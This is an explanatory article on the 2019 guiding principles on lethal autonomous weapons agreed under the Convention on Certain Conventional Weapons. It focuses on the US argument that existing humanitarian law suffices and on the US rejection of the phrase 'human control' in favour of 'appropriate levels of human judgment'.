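# The United States and the 2019 Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

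## What did states agree about autonomous weapons in 2019?

In November 2019, the member states of an international arms treaty met in Geneva and endorsed eleven short, non-binding guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The central principles are that the existing law of war applies in full to these weapons and that people remain answerable for how they use them. The United States endorsed the principles while opposing any new treaty on the subject. Many other governments accepted the same text as a step toward stricter rules.

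The states had no agreed definition of LAWS. Most delegations wanted to focus on autonomy in choosing and engaging targets, and they accepted that autonomy comes in degrees. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) gives the typical case of an unmanned craft that loses contact with its operators, keeps searching a set area for tanks or radars, and fires on what it finds.

### The treaty, the expert group and the consensus rule

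The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1981, an umbrella agreement with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook chapter by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The CCW had 125 members at the end of 2018, including the United States, Russia and China. The members, formally called the High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a Review Conference every fifth year.

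States began discussing autonomous weapons in informal meetings in 2014. In December 2016 the Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations. It is open to every CCW member, and international organizations and campaign groups also attend. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", so it cannot make rules. It reports to the annual meeting, where the High Contracting Parties decide what to do with the report.

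Both bodies work by consensus, so any one government can keep a sentence out of a text or hold up a whole report by objecting. Klare reports that in August 2018, opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others left the GGE able to recommend only more talks. Much of the guiding principles' vagueness comes from this rule, since the United States, Russia, Austria and Brazil all had to accept every line.

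States that lose patience with talks under the CCW can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. After a CCW protocol on landmines fell short of a ban in the 1990s, a separate process produced a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and another led to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Throughout 2019, campaigners raised the possibility of doing the same for autonomous weapons. But such a process needs a government to lead and pay for it, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin could not identify one in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of the 2019 talks.

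### From ten "possible" principles to eleven

The GGE met twice in 2018, on 9–13 April and 27–31 August, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. At the August session, Gill proposed a draft report listing points on which governments seemed to agree. Delegations negotiated for two days, arguing over how prescriptive the language should be, whether human rights law was relevant, and whether to discuss the "benefits" of autonomous weapons at all. The final version was much shorter than the draft. Delegates from the 88 states attending approved it at 1:15 a.m., after the last scheduled day had ended, according to *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, an article by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations.

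That report, the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), contained ten principles under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles". The GGE affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which let every government accept them without conceding its position on a treaty.

In November 2018 the annual meeting accepted the report and renewed the GGE's mandate. The GGE had recommended ten days of talks for 2019, and some states wanted twenty. Russia insisted on fewer, and the meeting settled on seven. In *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2019) blamed Russia alone for the cut.

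The 2019 chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, held the formal sessions on 25–29 March and 20–21 August, and tried to make up the lost time with informal consultations in May, June and August. France complained that these took place off the official agenda and without interpreters. Gjorgjinski used the consultations to test drafts. In the May draft, he placed new conclusions under each of the ten existing principles, and in the June draft he presented some of them as possible new principles.

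The August session overran, ending at 3:08 a.m. on Thursday 22 August (Acheson, 2019, *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*). By then the delegates had dropped the word "possible", added an eleventh principle and, at American insistence, removed "human control" from the report as a stand-alone phrase.

The High Contracting Parties endorsed the eleven principles at their meeting of 13–15 November 2019 and annexed them to the meeting's final report, published in French as the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019). Almost every state wanted the GGE to meet for thirty days over 2020 and 2021, but Russia, citing the CCW's poor finances, insisted on twenty. The states compromised on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The GGE was to use this time to work on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase whose meaning governments later disputed.

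### The eleven principles

The table below paraphrases all the principles and groups them by subject. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reprint the full text. IHL stands for international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

| Subject | 2019 letter | 2018 letter | What states affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (a) | (a) | IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons, including any autonomous ones that states may develop. |
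| Law | (e) | (d) | A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. |
| Responsibility | (b) | (b) | Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, across a weapon's whole life cycle, because accountability cannot pass to machines. |
| Responsibility | (c) | none | Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. Its form, timing and extent may vary with the setting and the weapon. |
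| Responsibility | (d) | (c) | States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. |
| Responsibility | (i) | (h) | Those who write policy should not treat the technology as if it were a person. |
| Safeguards | (f) | (e) | States developing or buying such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risks of terrorist acquisition and proliferation. |
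| Safeguards | (g) | (f) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. |
| Benefits | (h) | (g) | States should consider how the technology could help to uphold IHL. |
| Benefits | (j) | (i) | CCW talks and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. |
| Forum | (k) | (j) | The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue, since it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. |

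Article 36 (2019), a campaign group on weapons law, pointed out that principle (c) was the only addition to the 2018 list. The old (c) and every principle after it therefore moved down one letter, so "principle (c)" means accountability in a paper from 2018 but human-machine interaction in one from 2020.

Principle (c) came out of the growing attention to human control, but it sets no minimum level of control. It calls for compliance with the law and leaves each state to decide which people do what, and when, to achieve it. Under this wording, a state could require a person to approve each attack, or it could have people make the important decisions earlier, when they design and test the weapon and choose where to send it. The delegations tried but failed to agree on the type and degree of control required at each stage.

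Two other principles also mask disagreements. Principle (e) describes an Article 36 review, named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires it (as is the campaign group). Many states valued these reviews, but Austria objected that each government carries them out at its own discretion, so they do nothing to build a common international standard. On principle (h), states disagreed about whether autonomy helps or harms civilians. Russia and the United States argued that it could make force more precise, while Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought that it could undermine the law.

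The principles are not legally binding. The High Contracting Parties endorsed them in a meeting report rather than adopting them as a protocol, which states would then have had to join, and the 2019 text kept the "without prejudice" formula from the year before. Some principles use "must" and others "should", but the "must" creates no new duty. Where a principle repeats an existing obligation, as (a) does, the obligation comes from the older law.

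### Three rules of humanitarian law

Much of the text is about complying with IHL, so what it means in practice depends on what IHL requires of an attacker. Three rules matter most.

*Distinction* requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. For example, a weapon that searches for armored vehicles must not fire on a farmer's tractor.

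*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. An army may destroy an enemy supply truck, but not if the blast would be expected to bring down the crowded apartment block beside it.

*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to spare civilians. For example, a commander who can hit a depot next to a market just as well at midnight as at noon should wait for midnight.

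All three depend on facts that change. The truck may move away from the apartment block, or the market may open early. In an ordinary air strike, somebody usually looks at the target shortly before the attack. With a weapon that searches an area for hours, the person who launches it may have to judge the likely harm before knowing exactly what it will hit. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), Gjorgjinski's own account of the talks, includes the view that human judgment has to come reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. Several delegations held that human control depends on being able to intervene in a weapon's operation after someone has activated it, while others noted that there is always a point after which nobody can intervene.

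### The camps in 2019

On what to do next, the delegations fell into three broad camps.

The largest organized push was for a legally binding instrument, either a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty. Some supporters also wanted a moratorium in the meantime. LeGrone's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* cites a count by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, in which 30 states explicitly backed a treaty ban in November 2019. Austria, Brazil, Chile and Mexico were prominent supporters of a binding prohibition. The 30 also include China, whose 2018 proposal would have banned only the use, not the development or production, of a narrow class of fully autonomous systems that nobody could stop after activation. A few states on the 2018 list were not CCW members. But a count of individual declarations probably understates the support, because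 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, also favored a binding instrument.

France and Germany led a second camp, which wanted a political declaration. This would be a public set of commitments with political but not legal force, and it might lead to a code of conduct. They offered it in 2018 as a compromise that both supporters and opponents of a treaty might accept, and in 2019 they proposed to build it on the guiding principles. Article 36 noted that France and Germany had already presented the eleven principles as a "political declaration" through a diplomatic grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism.

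Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States were the core of the third camp, which saw no need for further legal measures because they believed IHL already covered the problem. South Korea had taken a similar position in 2018. These governments did not always act together. Russia alone opposed an increase in meeting days, and it held up the August 2019 session by denying that autonomy was a key characteristic of LAWS. The United States disputed the words "human control".

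A few proposals fell between the camps. Portugal suggested compiling the international law that already applied, along with good practices, in a non-binding document modeled on a 2008 document about private military companies. Argentina wanted better weapons reviews and more sharing of information about them.

Joshua Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, headed the US delegation, according to the participant lists for both the GGE (United Nations, 2019) and the November meeting (United Nations, *List of participants*, 2019). The delegation also included other State Department lawyers, such as Charles Trumbull and Amanda Wall, and Pentagon lawyers, including Karl Chang and Matthew McCormack. Robert Wood, the US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, appears on neither list. Individual statements are harder to attribute. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements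 from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) identifies the American speaker on 20 August 2019 only as "Mr.", so that statement can be attributed to the delegation but not to a named official.

Klare reports that on 29 August 2018 Dorosin told the GGE it was "premature to enter into negotiations on a legally binding instrument", and that he extended the objection to a political declaration and a code of conduct. This ruled out the French-German compromise as well as a treaty. A government can call negotiations premature and still accept that new rules may be needed later, but the United States went further and also claimed that existing law is already sufficient.

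## Why did the United States say existing law was enough?

The United States started from the rule that a state may use any weapon international law does not prohibit, so autonomous weapons need no law specifically permitting them. The American delegation made this point in the United States' *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), a statement from the informal talks that preceded the GGE. Some participants had argued that the Martens Clause already outlawed these weapons. This clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war, says that people keep the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" even where no specific rule covers their case. The delegation agreed that the clause had a place in the moral debate but denied that it bans any particular weapon. It read the clause as confirming only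 that the customary principles of IHL govern conduct when no specific rule applies.

Principle (a), under which international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, suited the United States because it adds nothing to the existing principles of that law. Britain also considered existing law sufficient, according to UNA-UK, though it showed some willingness to discuss human control.

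But a commander also needs to know how to use such a weapon lawfully. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a US working paper dated 28 March 2019, addressed that question and called existing IHL a "comprehensive framework" for the use of autonomy in weapons.

### Three ways to use an autonomous function

The paper's argument depends on the point that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind combatants and the parties to a conflict. The people using a weapon must therefore judge proportionality, whether or not the machine can. These rules also apply to attacks, and switching on a weapon may not be an attack. A command can also divide the work, with one officer deciding whether a precaution is feasible and another unit delivering the warning to civilians.

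The delegation then worked through three scenarios. In the simplest, an operator spots an enemy air-defense battery and launches a missile at it. Sensors on the missile pick up the target's electromagnetic emissions, and a computer compares them with stored signatures so that the missile can find its target after launch. The United States considered the legal analysis almost identical to that for a "dumb" weapon. The operator must still choose a military objective and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The homing function makes the missile unlawful only if it is so erratic that nobody could use the missile consistently with distinction and proportionality. If tests show that it simply improves accuracy, the operator may rely on it, and choosing the homing missile may count as a precaution.

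In the next scenario, the machine only provides information. Counter-battery radar, for example, traces incoming shells back to the gun that fired them, and an artillery crew uses the result to fire back. Distinction is harder here because a person may rely on an automated assessment to treat something as a military objective. The American test is whether that reliance is consistent with "due regard" for reducing the risk to civilians. This depends on how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives its assessment beside other information, and how urgent the decision is. If false positives are very rare, intelligence reports point to the same threat and the unit is in combat, a strike would seem reasonable. If the system often errs, the context contradicts its assessment and there is time, the operator should first look for more information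 as a precaution. Proportionality is a separate question, even if the identification is right.

The last scenario comes closest to what most delegations meant by LAWS. In this scenario, the weapon selects and engages targets that the operator did not know of when activating it. One example is an active protection system, which fires automatically at rockets or missiles heading for a vehicle or base. The other is a field of anti-tank mines, which a commander lays in a mountain pass because enemy tanks may come that way. The United States argued that the commander can still obey all three rules in both cases, even though no one intends to hit a specific object.

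A commander can satisfy the requirement of distinction by intending to attack only things that would be military objectives, such as incoming projectiles, and using a system that identifies them reliably enough to carry out that intention. The commander can also satisfy it by using the weapon to keep enemy forces out of an area that is itself a military objective.

To assess proportionality, the commander considers the risk of activating the system. The commander may judge that risk to be minimal for an active protection system that fires only at projectiles and whose rounds self-destruct in flight if they miss. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says the commander should also consider whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon is operating, how many military targets it is likely to find there, how well it selects them, and what each strike could do to people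 nearby.

Even if the expected harm is not excessive, the commander must take feasible precautions. These may include warning civilian aircraft, monitoring the system, or using torpedoes that sink if they miss. The paper also raised the possibility that using an autonomous weapon could itself be a precaution. A system that attacks only enemy forces entering an area might endanger fewer civilians than a marked minefield or an artillery barrage, and IHL might then favor using it.

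These examples show that the general rules can cover a weapon that chooses its own targets, but they are easy cases. Few other things look like incoming rockets, and neither example involves a weapon that moves through a town or attacks people. The mine example also supports the argument that existing law is not enough. The CCW has a protocol that specifically restricts how armies may use mines, because states decided that general principles needed supplementing.

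### One missile, two classifications

The American delegation returned to the importance of how a weapon is used in the United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the GGE on 22 September 2020. It gave the example of a missile that can recognize and attack enemy tanks. With the same hardware, the US military classifies the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular tank and fires at it, and as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds.

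Several delegations had just called LAWS inherently unpredictable. The United States asked them to consider whether they were objecting to a characteristic of the weapon or to their own assumptions about how someone would use it.

This is a good argument against a ban that defines weapons by their technical features, since the same missile could count as banned or allowed. It is weaker against all new rules, because if the danger lies in how people use a weapon, states could agree on limits on use, such as how large an area it may search and for how long.

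### Explaining the law or filling its gaps

On 28 May 2019, Paul Ney, the Pentagon's General Counsel, explained the broader theory behind these positions in his *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference* (Ney, 2019). He described the law of war as coherent and comprehensive. He argued that when a new technology appears, lawyers should explain how existing principles apply to it, rather than look for "gaps" and write new rules to fill them. He thought that delegations seeking a ban or a new principle of "human control" had misunderstood both the technology and the law.

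Ney openly acknowledged that such explanations also shape the law. Customary international law develops from what states do and what they believe the law obliges them to do. Ney wanted states that conduct military operations and intend to comply with the law to lead this work. The choice between explaining existing law and legislating therefore partly determines which states shape the law. Under the CCW's consensus rule, Costa Rica has as much formal say over a new protocol as the United States does, but it has far less military practice with which to influence custom.

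Ney also rejected the idea that the law of war is a compromise between winning and being humane. In the Pentagon's account, military necessity justifies the measures needed to defeat an enemy quickly and efficiently, as long as the law does not prohibit them, while humanity forbids suffering that serves no legitimate military purpose. The two reinforce each other. A bomb that misses is wasted and may kill civilians, so better aim serves both. Ney concluded that better military technology is likely to improve compliance with the law, and that states should avoid stigmatizing such technology or hastily setting new standards.

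This is hard to reconcile with principle (k), which the United States endorsed. The principle refers to a balance between the two interests, an idea that Ney dismissed as "oft-parroted". The American delegation had accepted the same wording in the 2018 list, nine months before the speech, and accepted it again that August. In its 2020 comments on (k), the United States praised the GGE as a place for expert and "non-politicized" discussion and did not mention the balance.

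The convergence argument works well for accuracy but not for every rule. Proportionality forbids some attacks that would help win a battle, and in those cases the military interest conflicts with protecting civilians. Ney's definition of military necessity allows for this because it excludes measures the law prohibits, however useful they are. The argument gives states a reason to be careful about restricting precise weapons, but a new restriction might still protect civilians.

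### Weapons reviews and principle (e)

Relying on existing law requires checking each new weapon against it. Principle (e) covers these checks, known as Article 36 reviews after the article of the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I that requires them. The United States has not joined that treaty. In its 2020 commentaries, it called the reviews a good practice but denied that Article 36 is customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty. It still carries out the reviews, and told the CCW talks in 2015 that its own policy had required them for many years.

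The principle's wording leaves room for this position, as the campaign group Article 36 noted in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). The principle opens with "In accordance with States' obligations", which ties the duty to the treaty and avoids implying that all of it binds every state. The United States could therefore endorse a sentence containing the word "must" and still regard its reviews as a matter of policy.

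Its proposals for conducting legal reviews were fairly detailed. Lawyers should advise from early in development and review the weapon again after any modification. They should also review plans to use an existing weapon in a significantly different way. This would cover the anti-tank missile if an army bought it to fire at chosen tanks and later began sending it out to search for them. Testing should be realistic enough to show how the weapon is likely to behave in different settings.

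Other delegations saw the difficulty in testing. In the March 2019 session, one delegation warned that algorithms may give different results in different environments and that a system that keeps learning is a serious challenge for reviewers, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). The 2018 United Nations report records the question of whether such a system would need a new review every time it changed itself. The American list of good practices covers modifications that people make but does not specifically address changes that a system makes in the field.

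### Humanitarian benefits and principle (h)

Principle (h), on using the technology to uphold IHL, came mainly from the United States, as Article 36 noted. The background is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE's first session that year. It gives five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves when they miss or are no longer needed.
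- Software can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians they would otherwise overlook.
- Better modeling can predict the damage from a strike more accurately.
- Automated targeting can hit military objectives with fewer or smaller warheads.
- Robots and defensive systems can take the first fire, which gives soldiers time to work out where it came from before they shoot back.

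The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before destroying it with a handful of the new laser-guided bombs.

In August 2018, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States repeatedly asked to explore the "advantages" or "benefits" of LAWS, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty*. Acheson (2018) reports in *Mind the downward spiral* that Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept principles that included the word "benefits". The final text contains neither word and instead calls for states to consider using the technology "in upholding compliance with IHL".

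The group Article 36 also objected to this version. It accepted that some new weapons may put civilians at less risk than the weapons they replace, but pointed out that the principle does not mention this comparison. It also rejected the idea that commanders need new technology to comply with the law, because they can always comply by calling off an attack. It argued, too, that the governments promoting the principle would not admit to having a compliance problem. The 2020 American commentary partly answers this objection, because the benefits it lists include reducing civilian deaths that occur even when everyone has obeyed the law.

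The American evidence is strongest where a person has already chosen the target. A laser-guided bomb does not select its target, and video analysis only informs a decision. Few of the examples involve weapons that find their own targets. Two that do are the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and attack tanks and armored vehicles, and a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Both are designed to attack objects rather than people.

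### The dispute over human rights law

Police and border guards use weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law sets the limits. Principle (a) refers only to international humanitarian law, and the advocacy group Article 36 complained that the principle sounds comprehensive but narrows the discussion.

The omission followed a dispute in August 2018. Acheson reports that the United States and Russia argued that international human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica insisted on a reference to it. UNA-UK reports only an objection to text stating that human rights law should guide the GGE's future work. Both accounts come from Reaching Critical Will, which Acheson was writing for and UNA-UK was relaying, and neither quotes the American delegation.

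The more limited version fits better with the United States' 2015 statement to the CCW talks that human rights law would play a "vital role" in any use of LAWS for law enforcement or for border or crowd control. A government can believe that and still want a treaty on the conduct of war to deal only with IHL. The states named the UN Charter, IHL and "relevant ethical perspectives" as guides for the GGE and left out human rights law, although principles (c), (d) and (e) refer to international law in general. The argument has continued. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the United States and Russia among the states whose demands weakened the GGE's latest text, which now covers only IHL instead of all international law.

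### What does the law require of an unpredictable weapon?

Article 36 objected to principle (a) mainly because no government had claimed that IHL did not apply, so affirming that it applied resolved none of the difficult questions. The group agreed with the United States that legal duties fall on people, and it criticized fellow campaigners for writing as if machines had to apply the rule of proportionality. It was more concerned that a military might authorize a system with too much freedom of action, leaving the commander formally accountable for results that no commander could reasonably have controlled.

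In a March 2019 statement to the GGE, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) agreed that distinction, proportionality and precautions already limit autonomy in weapons. But it said these rules "do not provide all the answers", and asked how much human supervision they require, how long and how widely a weapon may operate, and what minimum level of predictability is tolerable. It considered legal reviews essential but no substitute for internationally agreed limits. It added that ethics might require more than the law does, especially for weapons designed to target people.

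The ICRC and the United States also disagreed about when combatants must make the judgments that IHL requires. The ICRC held that they must be able to make them while the weapon is operating. In the American mine and active protection examples, the commander makes the main judgment before activation, and monitoring is one possible precaution. Principle (a) is compatible with both approaches, which give similar results for a system that fires at rockets for a few seconds. They could give very different results for a weapon that searches for targets overnight, because civilians may arrive after the commander has made the assessment.

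The American paper does require some predictability. A commander may rely on an autonomous function only to the degree that it performs accurately and consistently, so a weapon would fail this requirement if testing could not establish how it behaves. But the paper gives no threshold beyond phrases such as "sufficient reliability". A defender of the American position could fairly answer that IHL sets no maximum error rate for artillery either, and leaves commanders to act reasonably. However, armies have long experience of what is reasonable with artillery, and much less with weapons that learn or search for their own targets.

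In *Agenda item 5(a)*, a statement of 21 September 2020, the United States listed questions it considered worth exploring, including when a person may rely on a machine's assessment of a target and what to consider when judging proportionality for a weapon that selects its own targets. It proposed that the GGE answer them by clarifying what IHL already requires. States that disagreed about the need for new law might then find out whether they actually disagreed about the content of existing law.

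This is a reasonable order of work, and it commits the United States to more than repeating that the law applies. But it postpones the case for new rules until governments agree on what the existing ones mean, and in a body that decides by consensus, any government, including the United States, could block that agreement.

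## What did the United States mean by human responsibility, and why did it reject "human control"?

Suppose a soldier launches a missile that searches a valley for tanks. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the launch, judgment concerns who decided that force was justified and on what information, and control concerns who can steer the missile or call it off in flight. A soldier who decided carefully and will have to answer for the decision may still be unable to stop the missile.

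The GGE often conflated these ideas. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) told delegates that most states spoke of "human control" and a few of human intervention or judgment, and it treated these terms as names for one concept. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that the guiding principles used "responsibility" in two senses. Principle (b) requires humans to keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, which Human Rights Watch took to mean human control. The United States took it to mean legal responsibility, so it could endorse the principle without agreeing to require human control.

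### Who answers for what a weapon does

In its September 2020 commentaries, the United States proposed that the GGE adopt its reading of principle (b) as conclusions. Under these conclusions, a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons, and for what members of its armed forces do with these weapons. Individuals are responsible for any decision they make that IHL governs. They include designers, developers, officials who approve a purchase or deployment, commanders and operators. Their legal duties depend on their role and authority. Anyone judging a decision must consider what the person knew at the time, not what came to light later.

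The list does not include machines, which fits principle (i)'s warning to policymakers against treating the technology as a person. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a US working paper dated 28 August 2018, had already explained that machines are "not intervening moral agents". In many legal systems, another person's free choice can break the link between someone's act and the harm that follows. If an officer lends a colleague a rifle and the colleague unexpectedly murders someone, the colleague is legally to blame rather than the officer. The United States denied that a weapon could break the link in this way by selecting a target.

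The United States interpreted principle (d), which calls for accountability, mostly in terms of ordinary military administration. Under this reading, forces should have a clear chain of command and a system of military discipline, and they should report, investigate and, where appropriate, punish violations. The United States also counted testing and training as accountability measures. An officer who knows what a weapon is likely to do and has written procedures for using it can be held to a standard.

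The proposed conclusions also limit responsibility. Under one of them, unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such", because compliance with IHL depends on what people intend and expect and how much care they take, not only on the outcome. The words "as such" allow for a violation if, for example, a commander knew that the weapon was faulty. According to the commentaries, the duty to protect civilians still applies when forces use autonomous weapons.

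### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American alternative to human control begins with intent. The 2018 working paper says the key issue is ensuring that machines do what commanders and operators intend. A commander who intends to obey the law needs a weapon that behaves as expected.

The U.S. Department of Defense set out its rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which remained in force throughout the 2019–2021 talks with only administrative changes. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

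Much of the directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon damages something its operators did not mean to hit. The working paper gives two examples, an accidental strike on civilians and an attack on an approved target after a cease-fire. A weapon must therefore finish its attack within the time the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Testers must look for unexpected behavior in realistic conditions. Operators need training and an interface that shows the system's status and how to activate and deactivate its functions. In 2020 the United States proposed reading principle (c), on human-machine interaction, as calling for much the same testing, training and clear interfaces.

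The directive treats some uses more strictly than others. Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attack go through normal approval procedures, provided they do not select people as targets. A weapon that searches for tanks and destroys them needs approval from two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive every requirement of this review except the legal one. The directive does not apply to mines, although the delegation used anti-tank mines as one of its main examples of a weapon that lawfully selects its own targets.

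The working paper distinguishes judgment from control using the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively presses a button whenever the system recommends a strike. This operator has control but exercises little judgment. Automation can help people exercise judgment by taking over basic tasks and leaving them more time to understand the situation. In another example, an Air Force system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

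The button example is good, but it does little to weaken the case for human control. Human Rights Watch had reported that some states added words such as "meaningful" or "effective" to "human control" so that the control would not be illusory. The aircraft example is weaker, because the system does not attack anyone and there is little doubt about what the pilot would want. Neither example shows that someone can judge an attack well without the power to stop it.

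The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The working paper says that no single level of human judgment suits every context and that autonomous functions will probably become preferable to manual control in more situations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for not resolving the directive's ambiguities. "Meaningful human control" is no clearer without a definition, but its supporters wanted negotiations to set a minimum level of control. The United States opposed international standards, arguing that new technology would soon make them obsolete.

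That argument works better against detailed rules than against general ones. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it reissued the directive in 2023. In June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed a bill that would put the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

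The procedures around the phrase are less secure. Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon that month about a presidential memorandum ordering it to update the directive (Gallego 2026). According to the senator's office, the memorandum set a 90-day deadline and called for the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Other governments have no say in such a change, which is one reason to want an international standard.

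### Ney's argument against control

Paul Ney gave the fullest version of the American argument in his May 2019 speech. It has three premises.

*Autonomy can increase control.* Ney gave the example of a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which a human gunner could not do manually. More generally, a precise weapon gives people more control over the effects of force. But many delegations were also concerned with control over the weapon after activation, and even a very precise missile may be impossible to recall.

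Whether a weapon that can select targets replaces a human decision depends on how it is used. An operator can use the target selection function to lock on to a tank they have already chosen. This is true, but it implies that other uses do delegate something. The 2018 working paper, however, denied that decisions pass to the machine even with SMArt 155 artillery shells, which sense a programmed category of target and guide themselves to it. People choose the category but not the particular vehicle, and many of the objections to autonomous weapons concern the choice of particular targets.

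Ney said that existing treaties are meant to ensure distinction, proportionality and precautions, not to increase human control for its own sake. But later in the speech, while discussing lawful combatants, he quoted the view that the law of war presupposes that violations will be prevented "through the control of the operations of war by commanders". Controlling an operation is different from controlling a missile in flight, but the law evidently depends on some kind of control, and principle (d) itself refers to "human command and control".

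Ney concluded that control can be a useful means of complying with the law but should not be an end in itself. States could still require control even if it is only a means. Training and legal reviews are also means, and the United States recommends both. The American case therefore depends on the further claim that control is not always the best means.

Amanda Wall, a State Department lawyer on the delegation, made that claim at a seminar in Rio de Janeiro in 2020. Wall also said the GGE had heard almost as many descriptions of human control as there were delegations. Ekelhof, a United Nations disarmament researcher at the same event, thought the concept was worth clarifying and proposed asking what control is for, what it applies to and who exercises it. Wall hoped listeners would find the American measures much like meaningful human control. If the measures are similar, the United States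 objected less to the practices than to an international norm requiring them.

In its 21 September 2020 statement on agenda item 5(a), *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies*, the US delegation restated its position that IHL "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". This claim is about existing law, so it is not an argument against the new requirement that some governments wanted.

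### How "human control" left the 2019 report

The American objection to "human control" was already familiar by August 2019. ICT4Peace (2019), an organization that observed the March session, reported that the United States found the term open to divergent interpretations. Russia called it subjective and easy to politicize, and Australia preferred a broader idea of control. ICT4Peace suspected that some of these objections were delaying tactics but offered no direct evidence.

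The most detailed account of the August session, Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons* (2019), reports that the United States objected to every reference to human control. France, Russia and the United Kingdom were the most vocal of the other objectors. These countries particularly wanted to keep the term out of new principle (c), which Belgium and Ireland had proposed, according to the European Union's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020). They accepted "consideration of the human element" in the report instead. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried unsuccessfully to restore "human control".

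In the early hours of 22 August, the American delegation said it would be open to discussing human control in the future. Austria, Germany, Brazil, Chile and others said they therefore expected human control to be a key focus in 2020. But Acheson reports that the United States still considered the concept extremely problematic.

Acheson was writing for Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns against these weapons, so the account needs checking. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin also write that the stand-alone phrase was removed at American insistence, and that Brazil and Costa Rica criticized the decision. But they cite only the GGE's report for this, and they rely on Reaching Critical Will elsewhere in the chapter, so they may not be an independent source.

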